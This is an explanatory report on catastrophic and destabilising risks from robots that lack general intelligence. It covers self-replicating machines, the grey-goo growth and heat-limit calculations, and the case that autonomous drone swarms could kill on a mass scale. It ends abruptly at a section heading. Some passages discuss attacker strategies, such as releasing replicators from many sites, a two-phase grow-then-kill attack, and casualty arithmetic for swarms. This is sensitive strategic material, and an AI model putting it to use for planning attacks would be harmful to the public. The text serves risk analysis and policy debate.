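# Catastrophic and Destabilising Risks from Advanced Robotics without General Intelligence

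## What is meant by advanced robotics without general intelligence

Advanced robotics without general intelligence means capable, often autonomous machines whose control software handles a limited range of tasks. Examples include armed drones, self-driving cars, warehouse robots and today's humanoid robots (machines with roughly the shape and reach of a person). Much of the writing on AI and catastrophe is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine's ability to do most human cognitive work at a competitive cost. A smaller literature is about whether robots could kill very large numbers of people, cause wars or help someone seize a state before any machine has that ability.

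People who disagree about the risks from advanced robotics often mean different things by "robot". Some mean a machine that repeats a programmed motion, others one that steers itself, and others one that could replace a human worker anywhere.

### Automation, autonomy and general intelligence

An automated machine carries out steps that its designers fixed in advance. The standard case is a programmed factory arm, which follows a path that an engineer has set and picks up a part that arrives in the same place every time. This kind of arm can finish a cycle in as little as ten seconds, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* (2026), but it cannot adapt directly when the factory changes the tooling. The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, finds that these robots excel at repetitive work that demands millimetre precision at high speed.

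Autonomy begins when a machine uses its sensor data to choose its next action, without a person steering it. For example, many Ukrainian attack drones have a function called target lock, because Russian jamming often cuts the radio link shortly before impact. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* described this function in August 2026. The pilot finds and marks a target on the video feed, and the guidance software tracks it and corrects the drone's course to follow it. If jamming breaks the video or command link, the drone finishes the attack without the pilot.

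This takes very little intelligence. The Kyiv Independent compared the software to the predictive focus tracking that decent cameras have had for years. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst, said in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) that the computer compares camera images with stored examples and adjusts the engines or control surfaces, but does not "understand" the situation as an operator would.

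A machine can also be autonomous in one function and not in another. A drone with a target lock steers itself, but a person chose its target. An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Its operator may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where, as A News explained in a report on the weapons talks in Geneva. Governments have argued there for more than a decade over how to regulate these systems. Some autonomous weapons don't use artificial intelligence, while the pilot of a sophisticated drone may still make every decision about targets.

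How general a machine's intelligence is depends on the range of situations and tasks it can handle. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee published by Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR observed that self-driving cars are more general than the factory robots of the last century because they meet a wide range of situations, but that they can only drive. No robot has general intelligence, but one that did could change jobs. It might rewire an office in the morning, do the firm's accounts in the afternoon and start on a lathe the next day, with no more preparation than a new employee gets.

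Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for the extreme case, in which AI systems run their own mines, chip factories, power plants and robots, and could keep increasing in number even if every human died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee puts the chance at under 10 percent within twenty. Both treat it as a late milestone, far beyond the robots that most of the debate is about.

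### Why the line has blurred

How engineers built a robot's controller was long a fair guide to what the robot could do, but it no longer is. They used to program the motions by hand or have a person operate the machine remotely, and the result was clearly not a general intelligence. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, describes robotics foundation models, which developers train on several kinds of data at once, including text and images. Vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements, usually start from a model trained on web data. A robot that only folds towels may therefore run on a model derived from one that can also discuss unrelated subjects such as tax law.

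Developers sometimes use a language model instead of a specialised one. Astra, a language model from OpenAI, was not designed to act in the physical world. But *Humanoid robots are coming* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that it can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm and given video from the robot's point of view.

A robot controller built on a language model may still lack general intelligence, because the language model's general knowledge does not include the physical skill to handle objects. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a laboratory for robot safety, point out that such controllers still need training for the particular task and the particular robot body. Models trained on large and varied robot datasets fail on new manipulation tasks. The newest models do better in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, but only after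 training on a mixture made up largely of robot data and specially labelled examples.

The working definition is based on performance. A robot lacks general intelligence as long as its control software can handle only a limited range of tasks, whatever model that software was developed from. Astra with an arm attached is a borderline case, and one painting is not enough evidence to classify it. If the combination could do most human work at a competitive cost, it would fall outside the definition.

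The definition also excludes general intelligence only in the machines. The people who direct them, such as military commanders, terrorists or dictators, still have it. In most of the scenarios that worry people, humans choose the purpose and do the planning, and use robots for their numbers, reach and obedience. Runaway self-replication is the exception, because the machines would have to keep going without human help.

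### Catastrophic and destabilising

In this report, a catastrophe means mass death or a lasting loss of human control over society. Vermeer and colleagues give some sense of the scale in a table that grades what attackers might do with hijacked robots. They list general warfare by a hostile state and multiple mass-casualty events caused by an organised group as "catastrophic damage", and a single mass-casualty event caused by one person one grade lower, as "considerable damage". They set no death toll separating the grades, and any such number would be arbitrary, but their grading does not count every terrible attack as a catastrophe.

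A technology is destabilising if it makes war, arms racing or the seizure of power more likely. A weapon can do this by changing incentives, even if it has not killed many people.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 shows how robots without general intelligence can be destabilising. Ukrainian forces hid drones in trucks, brought them close to Russian air bases and, by Ukraine's account, hit 41 aircraft. UNIAN reports that some drones lost their signal and, again by Ukraine's account, used AI to continue along a planned route. The loss of parked aircraft is not a catastrophe in the sense above, but a government that fears losing its own air force the same way has a new reason to strike first in a crisis, or to buy the same weapons before its rival does.

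Alt and colleagues describe a process in which machines take over most of the physical work in a sector, owners rebuild workplaces around the machines, and people lose the practical knowledge to run or repair what they once ran themselves. They compare it to building cities for cars, which planners now struggle to undo. If this went far enough across a whole society, it would amount to a lasting loss of human control, and it could happen without a war, an arms race or a coup.

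A risk can be both catastrophic and destabilising, as an irreversible coup carried out with robot soldiers would be. But evidence that a risk is one is not evidence that it is the other, and many arguments about military robots go from "this makes war more likely" to "this could kill millions" without supplying the steps in between.

### What robots can and cannot do in 2026

Factories have used robots successfully for decades, mostly as fixed arms. The International Federation of Robotics, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), counted a record five million industrial robots at work in 2025, up 9 percent in a year. Only about 7,000 humanoid robots went to industrial and professional users that year, and carmakers that test them usually have fewer than ten, according to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026), a Bulgarian summary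 of the federation's figures.

The humanoids there do simple work, and they do it slowly. At a Chinese maker of wheel bearings, a humanoid takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15, City News Service reported. It succeeds more than 98 percent of the time, but only after about 15,000 rounds of gripping practice. Humanoids are not expected to take on wiring, welding or painting in car plants for at least another eight years, according to the same report. Michael Tam of the Chinese manufacturer UBTech, which has little reason to understate its robots' performance, said they are 30 to 50 percent as productive as humans, and only on certain tasks such as stacking boxes, according to *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* (Ngo, 2026).

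In BMW's trial in South Carolina, the best-known success, one model of humanoid loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over roughly 1,250 hours. According to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* (2026), the robot performed a single operation throughout, in a space prepared for it, and humanoids in general slow down or stop when the part or its position changes.

Homes are harder for robots because no two are alike. The American company Figure tested its humanoids on tidying, towel-folding and bed-making in 30 homes where they had received no training, and the robots completed 56 percent of the trials. A version trained without the company's dataset of human behaviour completed 9 percent. Figure reported these results itself, and *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Market Business News, 2026) relayed them. They show rapid progress,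 though the robots still failed nearly half the time. Figure's competitor 1X takes orders for a home robot whose owners can schedule a remote human expert to supervise it on difficult tasks.

Athletic displays are a poor guide to how well robots handle practical tasks. At the 2026 robot games in Beijing, a humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person has; the best time a year earlier was over 20 seconds. Yet when a robot from the start-up Physical Intelligence attempted a set of household challenges, most of them trivial for an eight-year-old, it succeeded 52 percent of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of them. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) reports both results and attributes the gap to the difficulty of handling objects. The floor stays still when a robot runs or dances,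 but a bag of crisps changes shape when picked up, and the robot has to predict how. The most impressive demonstrations still involve tasks that take a person a few minutes, whereas a job like rebuilding an engine takes hours.

Autonomy has gone furthest into regular use in war, partly because of what the job requires. According to Hindustan Times, making a robot do a task once is much easier than making it do the same task hundreds of times a day for years. An attack drone that explodes on impact only has to work once, so it needs no sense of touch and its battery only has to last for a single flight. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, citing Reuters, describes a Ukrainian pilot, call sign Mex, who hit what looked like a tank about 20 kilometres away and said he would have had no chance without the onboard guidance.

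It is less clear how autonomous these drones are. An analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment told Business Insider that every system now on the battlefield remains under substantial human control. But a specialist interviewed by UNN described an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it then searches for and identifies the target on its own. He also warned that a navigation error on a long flight could cause such a drone to attack friendly troops or civilians, and he expects operators to remain necessary for years. Outsiders can seldom check either account because, as A News notes, public information does not always show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

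Robots are also changing so fast that any description of their current state soon becomes unreliable. The average price of a humanoid from the Chinese firm Unitree fell 72 percent between 2023 and 2025. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble others of its kind, while the International Federation of Robotics expects no mass adoption of humanoids as universal helpers in the near or medium term. Both forecasts may be biased, because Gajewski has a company to promote and the federation represents an industry that mostly sells conventional robot arms.

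### Four positions

Four views of the danger compete.

- Self-replicating machines, which build working copies of themselves, could multiply beyond anyone's control even though their software falls far short of general intelligence.
- Autonomous weapons could kill on a mass scale, because a few people could launch more of them than any army could supply with pilots.
- Robot forces would strengthen dictators, because a ruler or a plotter would no longer need thousands of soldiers willing to obey.
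- Robots alone are not the danger, and catastrophe becomes a serious prospect only when general intelligence, or an adversary equipped with it, can direct them in large numbers.

Vermeer and colleagues come closest to the last view. They expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think the worst cases would involve millions of capable machines that a single software update could put under hostile control. However, their paper excludes robots that an enemy state might build for war, so it does not address fears about autonomous weapons.

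The fear of runaway replication depends on whether machines can reproduce without general intelligence, when they still struggle with a change of part. On weapons, people disagree about whether defences can keep pace with drones, who can obtain drones, and whether agreements can limit the supply. Autonomous weapons could also cause arms races and make war more likely, even if they never kill on a mass scale. Robotics could itself lead to general AI. If it does, a world full of capable robots without general intelligence may not last long, and the claim that robots alone are harmless would provide little reassurance.

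## The case that self-replicating machines could run out of control

Bacteria have no brains, yet they multiply wherever they find food and tolerable temperatures. One of the older fears about machines is that they could do the same. If a machine can copy itself with no more understanding than a bacterium has, the weakness of today's robot software offers no protection. Each copy can make further copies, so the number grows exponentially, and releasing a single machine in the wrong place could be as dangerous as releasing a million.

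The argument concerns self-replicating machines, or replicators. A factory that makes robots is a replicator only if the robots can build another factory.

### What a machine needs in order to copy itself

The mathematician John von Neumann (1951) showed in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* how a machine could build a copy of itself. One might expect this to be impossible, because a machine must contain a full description of what it builds as well as the equipment to carry out that description, which would seem to make it more complicated than its products. Living things, however, produce offspring as complicated as themselves.

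He imagined a machine in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of elementary part float in large numbers. His design has four components:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description without acting on its contents.
- The controller, C, makes A build the machine and B copy the description, then inserts the copy into the new machine and releases it.
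- The description is a set of instructions for building A, B and C together.

With this description loaded, A builds a second set of A, B and C, B copies the description, and C puts the copy inside the new machine. The new machine is identical to the original and can repeat the process.

Von Neumann had the description cover only the three working components, so that it would not have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end. The machine uses the description twice. A follows it as instructions, and B copies it without interpreting it.

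A machine's offspring can reproduce on their own only if the machine also copies its description into them. A constructor alone could build another constructor if someone gave it the right description, but the new one would contain no description and could build nothing until someone supplied one. For this reason, Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, does not count the constructor alone as reproducing itself. He also excludes the copier, which duplicates any description it receives but never builds another copier.

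Doubrovinski aims to distinguish things that reproduce themselves from things that their surroundings copy. He works with cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change state according to a fixed rule and the states of their neighbours. Under one simple rule, a cell switches on whenever a neighbour is on, so the "on" state spreads across the grid. Under another, the grid duplicates any pattern. In both cases the copying results entirely from the rule, not from anything the pattern does.

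His definition sets four conditions for a self-reproducer. Its copies must increase without limit. It must divide into a code and a machine, such that only changes to the code appear in the offspring. The code must contain enough information to determine the machine. And the code must stop multiplying if someone removes the machine. He proves that this definition excludes both grid rules. Whether it includes von Neumann's design depends on hypotheses that he states but has not proved. The work is a preprint.

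None of the four conditions requires intelligence, learning or a goal. Von Neumann found a threshold of complexity, below which machines can only build things simpler than themselves and above which they can build their equals or better. *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes the first working version of his design, in software. Pesavento completed it with R. Nobili in 1994, after extending von Neumann's rules to simplify the design.

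Von Neumann compared the description in his design to a gene, and noted that random changes to it would act like mutations, which are usually fatal but occasionally passed on. He intended this. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he considered self-replication alone trivial, since crystals do it, and wanted to work out the logic of machines that could evolve. A replicator that evolves might lose whatever safeguards its designers gave it.

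The description can also include instructions for an additional machine, such as a weapon, that every generation then builds along with its own offspring. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, traces the idea of using a replicator as a general-purpose factory back to von Neumann's work.

However, von Neumann assumes a reservoir of finished parts and does not say where the energy comes from. His proof shows that a machine without intelligence can assemble a copy of itself from those parts, but not that it can also mine and refine the materials and manufacture the parts. How much of this a real system can do for itself (its closure) is an engineering question.

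### From *Engines of Creation* to Bill Joy

The fear of runaway replicators became widely known through nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described assemblers, molecular machines that would build objects by putting molecules in chosen positions and could build more assemblers. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" able to eat almost anything could outcompete real ones, spread like blowing pollen and destroy the biosphere within days. He thought this could start with a simple laboratory accident.

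People called the scenario "grey goo", although the machines need not be grey or gooey. The name was meant to emphasise that replicators could wipe out life without being superior to it in any way people would value. The idea took up only two paragraphs and a footnote in the book, according to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*, but popular outlets amplified it, including *Omni* magazine in 1986.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Bill Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended the fear beyond molecular machines. He argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines share a "dangerous amplifying factor" because they can replicate, so one robot could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also argued that the new technologies would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information,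 but he expected the new technologies to require only knowledge, without large facilities or rare materials.

Joy wanted researchers to give up work on self-replicating technologies, a policy known as relinquishment. In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that their development was inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. Their dispute was about policy, and neither position includes much about how fast replicators could spread or what would stop them.

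### How fast replicators could multiply

In the month that Joy's essay appeared, Robert Freitas, a research scientist at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, tried to estimate how quickly molecular machines could convert all living matter into copies of themselves, and what would slow them down. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) used "ecophagy" to mean the eating of an ecosystem.

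Freitas began with the smallest machine that might be able to copy itself. It would have two molecular arms, a simple onboard computer and about 70 million atoms. Its mass would be about one gigadalton, or 1.7×10⁻¹⁸ kilograms, which is close to estimates for the smallest living cells. Drexler had designed an arm on paper that could make about a million placements a second, so Freitas took 100 seconds as a plausible minimum for building a copy, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

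Freitas put the mass of all living things at about 5×10¹⁵ kilograms. About 23 percent of this is carbon, enough to make roughly 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators. A population growing from 1.7×10⁻¹⁸ to 10¹⁵ kilograms has to increase by a factor of about 6×10³², which takes about 109 doublings, or about three hours at 100 seconds per doubling.

Freitas's own figure is about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours, because he used a formula for continuous growth, in which every part of an unfinished copy starts work at once. If a copy has to be complete before it starts work, the mass doubles every 100 seconds and the process takes the full three hours.

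For most of that time there would be almost nothing to see. The replicators would weigh about a tenth of a milligram in total after one hour and about eight tonnes after two. By the end of the third hour they would reach about half of their final mass, so anyone who waited for visible damage would have only minutes left to respond.

The doubling time therefore matters far more than the starting mass. Suppose a factory weighing 100 tonnes can build a complete copy of itself in a year, and every copy does the same. The factory starts out about 6×10²² times as heavy as Freitas's replicator and needs only 23 doublings to reach a billion tonnes, but those doublings take 23 years. After ten years, the factories would weigh about 100,000 tonnes in total, roughly as much as one large aircraft carrier. So a fear based on three-hour growth does not apply to machines made of steel and motors, even if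 they can replicate.

The arithmetic doesn't prove that even the molecular version would happen. A bacterium that doubled every 20 minutes would complete 109 doublings in a day and a half, yet bacteria have existed for billions of years without consuming the biosphere, because each species can digest only certain materials and needs a suitable temperature and acidity. Grey goo would have to escape those limits as well as replicate quickly, so Freitas assumed a replicator that could eat every kind of living matter.

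### The limit set by heat

Even an unrestricted replicator would produce heat. Freitas used Drexler's estimate that building a kilogram of carbon-rich machinery would release about 100 megajoules, around five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. If replicators converted the whole biosphere into such machinery in hours, the Earth's surface would become hot enough to burn their food.

He turned this into a speed limit. The Earth's surface radiates more heat as it warms, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. Choosing a maximum temperature therefore fixes how much waste heat the replicators can release each second. The shortest possible time for the last doubling, in seconds, is then

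t = E ÷ (2.8×10⁷ × T⁴ − 1.75×10¹⁷),

where E is the heat released in that doubling in joules, T is the surface temperature in kelvins, and the last number is the power that arrives from the Sun in watts.

Freitas assumed that climatologists would immediately detect a warming of about 4°C. In his simplified model, this means a temperature of 285 kelvins, at which the surface can shed about 10¹⁶ watts on top of the Sun's heat. At that rate, the last doubling, which releases about 5×10²³ joules, takes about 20 months. Freitas gives 20 months for the whole process, but by his own rule the earlier doublings limited by heat would together take about another 20 months, for a total of roughly three years.

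Replicators that did not need to stay hidden could work faster. If the temperature rose to 300 kelvins, about 19 degrees above the starting point, the process would take about seven months. The population would reach 50 million tonnes in under three hours, but heat would then slow the last 17 or so doublings, which would take the rest of the seven months. Freitas concluded that fast replicators would be detectable by their heat, and that slow ones would leave time for a defence.

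He found other limits, but designers could get around most of them. Some proposed molecular machinery contained far more sulphur than living things do, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. Even then, 109 doublings would take only about five days, and designers might choose different materials. Very slow replicators would have to remove somewhere between 0.4 and 10 percent of all living matter each year to outpace natural regrowth.

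Distance also limits how fast replicators could spread. Drifting from a single place on a wind of ten metres a second, they would take three to four weeks to reach the other side of the world. If someone released them at a million evenly spaced sites, they would cover the gaps in about 40 minutes. Distance would therefore slow an accident in one laboratory far more than a planned attack from many sites.

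### Objections to Freitas's conclusion

Within weeks of publication, two readers argued on mailing lists that Freitas's numbers did not support his reassurance. The programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, praised the calculations but called the 20-month scenario absurd. In that scenario, replicators consume the biosphere while people watch only the global temperature. Finney objected that people would notice much sooner that New York had disappeared. The criticism is fair, but it does little to weaken Freitas's conclusion, because it implies that detection would be even easier than he claimed.

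Finney's point about efficiency is stronger. The time limit is proportional to the heat released per kilogram, and Freitas's figure of 100 megajoules is high compared with nature. By his own figures, plants and other photosynthesisers dissipate only about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and Drexler thought that 0.1 might be possible in theory. Finney calculated that at 10 megajoules the time limit falls from seven months to about three weeks. Freitas had expected early designs to be wasteful, particularly if they had to digest many different materials, and he knew of no design that came near the theoretical minimum. That is a reasonable assumption about early replicators, but later ones could be more efficient.

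Finney also objected that Freitas treated detection as difficult and defence as easy. In one of Freitas's examples, about 10²¹ defensive nanomachines would inspect every cell of every plant, animal and fungus on Earth about once a year. Finney thought this system would be among the most advanced nanotechnology imaginable, whereas the attackers in the same analysis used energy less efficiently than green plants. He argued that replicators could have destroyed the world many times over before anyone built such a system.

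Peter McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, found a gap in the heat argument. Freitas calculated the heat from converting living matter into machines, but a replicator could kill organisms without converting them. It might turn a tenth of the nearby biomass into copies and cut up and store the rest. Destruction could then spread about ten times as fast for the same heat. McCluskey suspected that deadlier strategies existed, and said that any limit should be based on the least energy needed to disable living things.

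This objection is the most serious, because mass death would come long before the replicators had converted the last forest into machinery. The effects of Finney's and McCluskey's corrections also multiply together. If the replicators were ten times as efficient and converted only a tenth of what they destroyed, seven months would become about two days. Neither man offered a design that could achieve this, and at such speeds the wind and the supply of scarce elements would probably become the limits instead. Still, the reassuring part of Freitas's analysis depends on two assumptions that an attacker would try to make false.

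One of Freitas's scenarios shows how little time detection could leave for a response. He considered airborne replicators that would run on sunlight and build themselves almost entirely from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the air. He thought them very difficult to make but possible in theory. If the wind did not slow them, they would take about 1.85 days to block 1 percent of sunlight, which existing instruments could detect, and only 3.5 more hours to block nearly all of it.

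Freitas proposed a defence using a fleet of non-replicating machines, dropped from a million sites, each carrying a piece of a fine net. The fleet would need about 24 hours to sweep the atmosphere once, so it would be too late to keep the sky clear unless better dust monitors detected the replicators sooner. Freitas anticipated this problem and argued that the defence could catch up, because growth would stop being exponential once the replicators blocked the sunlight they lived on. But the sky would already be dark when the defence began, and it could begin only if somebody had built the fleet beforehand. McCluskey argued more generally that early detection often fails to prevent a disaster, citing wildfires, AIDS and military invasions.

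### Manufacturing without replicators

Four years later Drexler himself argued that the discussion had gone wrong. He and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) in the journal *Nanotechnology*. They argued that nobody who wanted molecular manufacturing would need to build a runaway replicator, though they did not deny that the laws of physics permit one.

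The early proposals relied on replication because one molecular machine makes almost nothing, so producing a useful quantity of goods requires an enormous number of them. Phoenix and Drexler pointed out that a production system can grow without containing any machine that copies itself. In ordinary industry, for example, lathes make parts for other lathes, but no lathe carries the plans for a lathe, finds its own iron ore and builds another one. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) said the message of their paper was that systems without self-replication are simpler and more efficient.

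A runaway replicator would therefore take deliberate engineering. Designers would have to add abilities that are useless in a factory, such as moving about outdoors and using untreated natural materials. Phoenix and Drexler considered deliberate abuse of advanced manufacturing, especially to make weapons, a more serious danger than runaway replication. Drexler complained that fear of grey goo had diverted attention from research priorities and strategic competition.

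Drexler had reason to want the subject dropped, since the fear threatened a field he had helped found. Finney had already suspected the Foresight Institute, which Drexler founded to promote nanotechnology, of playing down grey goo for political reasons. But the argument about incentives doesn't depend on Drexler's motives. A manufacturer gains nothing from a product that can escape and feed itself, and would have to spend more to develop one.

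Engineers can also leave out one of von Neumann's components, the machine's description of itself. In a "broadcast architecture", which Freitas recommended as an inherently safe form of replication, the machines instead follow instructions transmitted from outside. They can multiply while they receive these instructions, but not if they escape or someone switches off the transmitter.

### Accident and malice

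The fear that a laboratory accident could release runaway replicators looks weaker than it once did. An accident could threaten the biosphere only if someone had already built a machine that could feed itself in the wild, which is the difficult part. Freitas, who took the danger seriously, thought such replicators highly unlikely to arise solely by accident. A robot that assembled copies of itself from purchased motors and chips would be a replicator only in a weak sense, and would stop copying itself once it ran out of supplied parts.

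Mutation is unlikely to close this gap. Most random changes to a machine's description are fatal, as von Neumann noted, and a change that turned a factory machine into one that could digest a forest would have to produce many new abilities at once. Engineers can also make copying very accurate. Von Neumann worked through a case in which three unreliable machines compare their results after every step. A calculation that would average 100 errors on one machine then fails about once in 33 million attempts. If copying a replicator were this reliable, a factory could make a million copies with about a 3 percent chance that any of them would be faulty.

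An accident would also start in one place. Replicators in the middle would run out of food, and only those at the edge would keep multiplying. Freitas noted that such growth is much slower than exponential. People would have time to respond, though containing the replicators might still be hard.

The remaining risk of an accident comes from deliberate work on machines that forage for themselves, especially experiments that let such machines evolve. Freitas wanted an immediate international moratorium on building them in hardware but would still have allowed simulations. The relinquishment Joy proposed would have given up far more, because it covered a much wider range of research. A narrow ban blocks little that manufacturers want and removes most of the ways an accident could begin.

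Deliberate release is harder to dismiss, because an attacker would choose the conditions that make replicators most dangerous. The attacker could release them in many places at once, so the wind would no longer slow their spread much, or let them multiply quietly before switching them from copying to killing. Freitas considered this two-phase attack the best strategy for someone who wanted only to destroy. He thought defenders would have several advantages in the first phase, but that only advance preparation would remain a full advantage in the second. No such preparation exists against molecular replicators, and there is little reason to fund it while nobody knows how to build them.

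That ignorance is the main protection, and it also weakens Joy's claim about individuals. Freitas expected that building a replicator able to eat living matter would take a long, deliberate effort, which points to a government or a large laboratory. Joy's worry would become stronger after the first success, because a thief could copy the replicator's description for almost nothing, although he would still need a constructor able to read it. Until then, a group that wanted a weapon that multiplies would do better to start with a bacterium or a virus, and a group that wanted killer robots could use ones that do not replicate.

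Large replicating machines present a different danger. A population of factories that doubled every year would be visible from its first years, and it would depend on mines, power lines and land that people could cut off or occupy. It could still do great harm if its owner wanted it to keep growing and could prevent anyone from stopping it.

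## The case that autonomous weapons could kill on a mass scale

Ordinary factories can make weapons by the million, even if the weapons cannot copy themselves. But someone who buys a million rifles also needs a million people to fire them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that autonomous weapons remove this need, so a handful of people could kill on a scale that used to take an army.

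### The scalability argument

In November 2017, Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on dangerous technologies, brought the argument to a wide audience with a short film, *Slaughterbots*. In the film, a company demonstrates tiny drones that recognise and kill individual people. Terrorists soon obtain the drones and use them to carry out massacres. The drones are computer graphics, but Russell meant them to illustrate a real property of autonomous weapons.

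Russell compared autonomous weapons with Google when he spoke to Lucien Crowder (2017) of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Google can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because its software repeats the same steps for each customer, and the company buys more hardware when it needs more capacity. Once a machine can decide to kill, Russell said, "you can have as much death as you want." How many people one actor can kill then depends on how many weapons that actor can make or buy, rather than on how many people will carry out the order.

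Russell accepts that autonomy adds little to a small attack. Someone with a few dozen drones might as well use human pilots, who for now are more effective. Pilots become impractical only with tens of thousands of drones, which is why he told Breaking Defense (2019) that the real barrier is mass production. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, Russell expected small numbers of home-made weapons to raise the civilian casualties of a single attack from the tens to the hundreds. He thought large swarms could cause tens of thousands of casualties and eventually millions.

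The comparison with Google slightly overstates how easily autonomous weapons can be scaled up. Copying software costs almost nothing, but somebody has to build, store, maintain and transport every drone. Autonomy greatly reduces the number of people needed per weapon, but some are still needed, and they can refuse, make mistakes or talk to the police.

### Why narrow abilities are enough

To kill indiscriminately, a drone has to detect a person and fly to them without hitting anything. It doesn't need language, long-term planning or the skill at handling objects that today's robots lack. Russell told Crowder that the task was probably easier than driving a car, because the weapon could fail far more often. He thought 50 percent reliability would be fine for such a weapon, whereas a car that completed only half its journeys safely would be useless. Building the weapon would take good engineering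 but no research breakthrough, and he guessed that a crash programme like the Manhattan Project could produce one in under two years.

Felix Choussat, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that armies still rely on human pilots because a drone on a battlefield has to tell a camouflaged ally from an enemy, ignore decoys and find the weak points of armoured vehicles (Choussat, 2026). Only humans can do this reliably at present, he writes, but someone who wanted to kill civilians would not need to do any of it. He cites a remark by Ukraine's Azov brigade that an attacker with no concern for civilians can just strike whatever is moving.

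This makes the limits of current software less reassuring. A drone that cannot tell a farmer from a soldier is a poor military weapon, but it can still kill both. General intelligence might make such weapons better at telling targets apart, but they are dangerous without it.

Choussat concludes that two barriers remain. The first is integrating navigation, sensing and guidance, which already exist separately, into one small, cheap machine. The second is motive. Most states do not want to build an indiscriminate weapon, but he thinks some might be tempted as costs fall, either to deter stronger enemies or to arm proxies. In his view, the other non-nuclear weapons of mass destruction are poor deterrents. Chemical weapons are hard to spread across a whole city yet invite severe retaliation, and biological weapons act slowly and endanger the side that uses them, whereas a drone swarm could threaten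 one city without its effects spreading further.

Combining the components may be a bigger obstacle than Russell allows. He considered them available in 2017, yet almost nine years later Choussat still describes the work as unfinished. Either the engineering is harder than it looks, or nobody able to do it has wanted to enough. The second explanation fits Choussat's account, but it also means that a lack of motive has so far been enough to keep the work from being finished.

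Readers who discussed the essay online mostly attacked its account of motive:

- Some objected that anyone willing to kill indiscriminately already has cheaper and simpler means, while most armed forces want to spare at least some of the people in an area.
- Others doubted that terrorist groups could manage the software, which would need long testing by scarce engineers under the eyes of intelligence services.
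- One reader thought that weak states would acquire such fleets to deter invasion, much as nuclear states hold their arsenals, and that building them would require a visible industrial effort.
- Another asked what was new, since international law already forbids using conventional weapons to massacre civilians.

The objection about cheaper means is convincing for a lone attacker or a small cell, but weaker for a state or a large armed group without an air force, which has few other ways to threaten a distant city. Defenders of the essay made this point, and added that smuggling the weapons would become easier once large militaries had stockpiled them. They also replied that deterrents become more dangerous as more states hold them, because any regional crisis could then turn into mass killing.

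Zachary Kallenborn, a consultant who specialises in drone swarms and weapons of mass destruction, argued in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) that a deterrent has to be reliable, and that a government threatened with a swarm might well believe its defences would stop it. If he is right, states have less reason to build these weapons than Choussat supposes.

### How many people would die

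Autonomy takes away one limit on the size of an attack, but the death toll depends on other things too. A simple formula separates them:

expected deaths = weapons launched × share arriving × share striking

The share arriving is the proportion of weapons that reach a place with people despite defences and breakdowns. The share striking is the proportion of those that then kill someone, counting one death per weapon.

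Rough numbers illustrate the formula. Choussat reports that 75 percent of some types of drone never reach their targets in current wars, so a quarter arrive. If half of those then kill someone, which is the reliability Russell thought would be enough, one weapon in eight causes a death. An attacker would need 80,000 weapons to kill 10,000 people and eight million to kill a million. The 75 percent figure comes from battlefields full of jammers and nets, and civilians have much less protection. The 50 percent figure is Russell's view of what an attacker would accept, not a test result.

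The shares would also change with the size of the attack. A large enough swarm might exhaust the defences, letting more of the later drones through, but people would take shelter once the killing began, and several drones might pursue the same person. The outcome could also differ widely from the expected figure, because identical machines tend to fail together. A single software fault could stop a whole swarm, whereas a thousand soldiers would not all make the same mistake at once.

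### The exchange between Scharre and Russell

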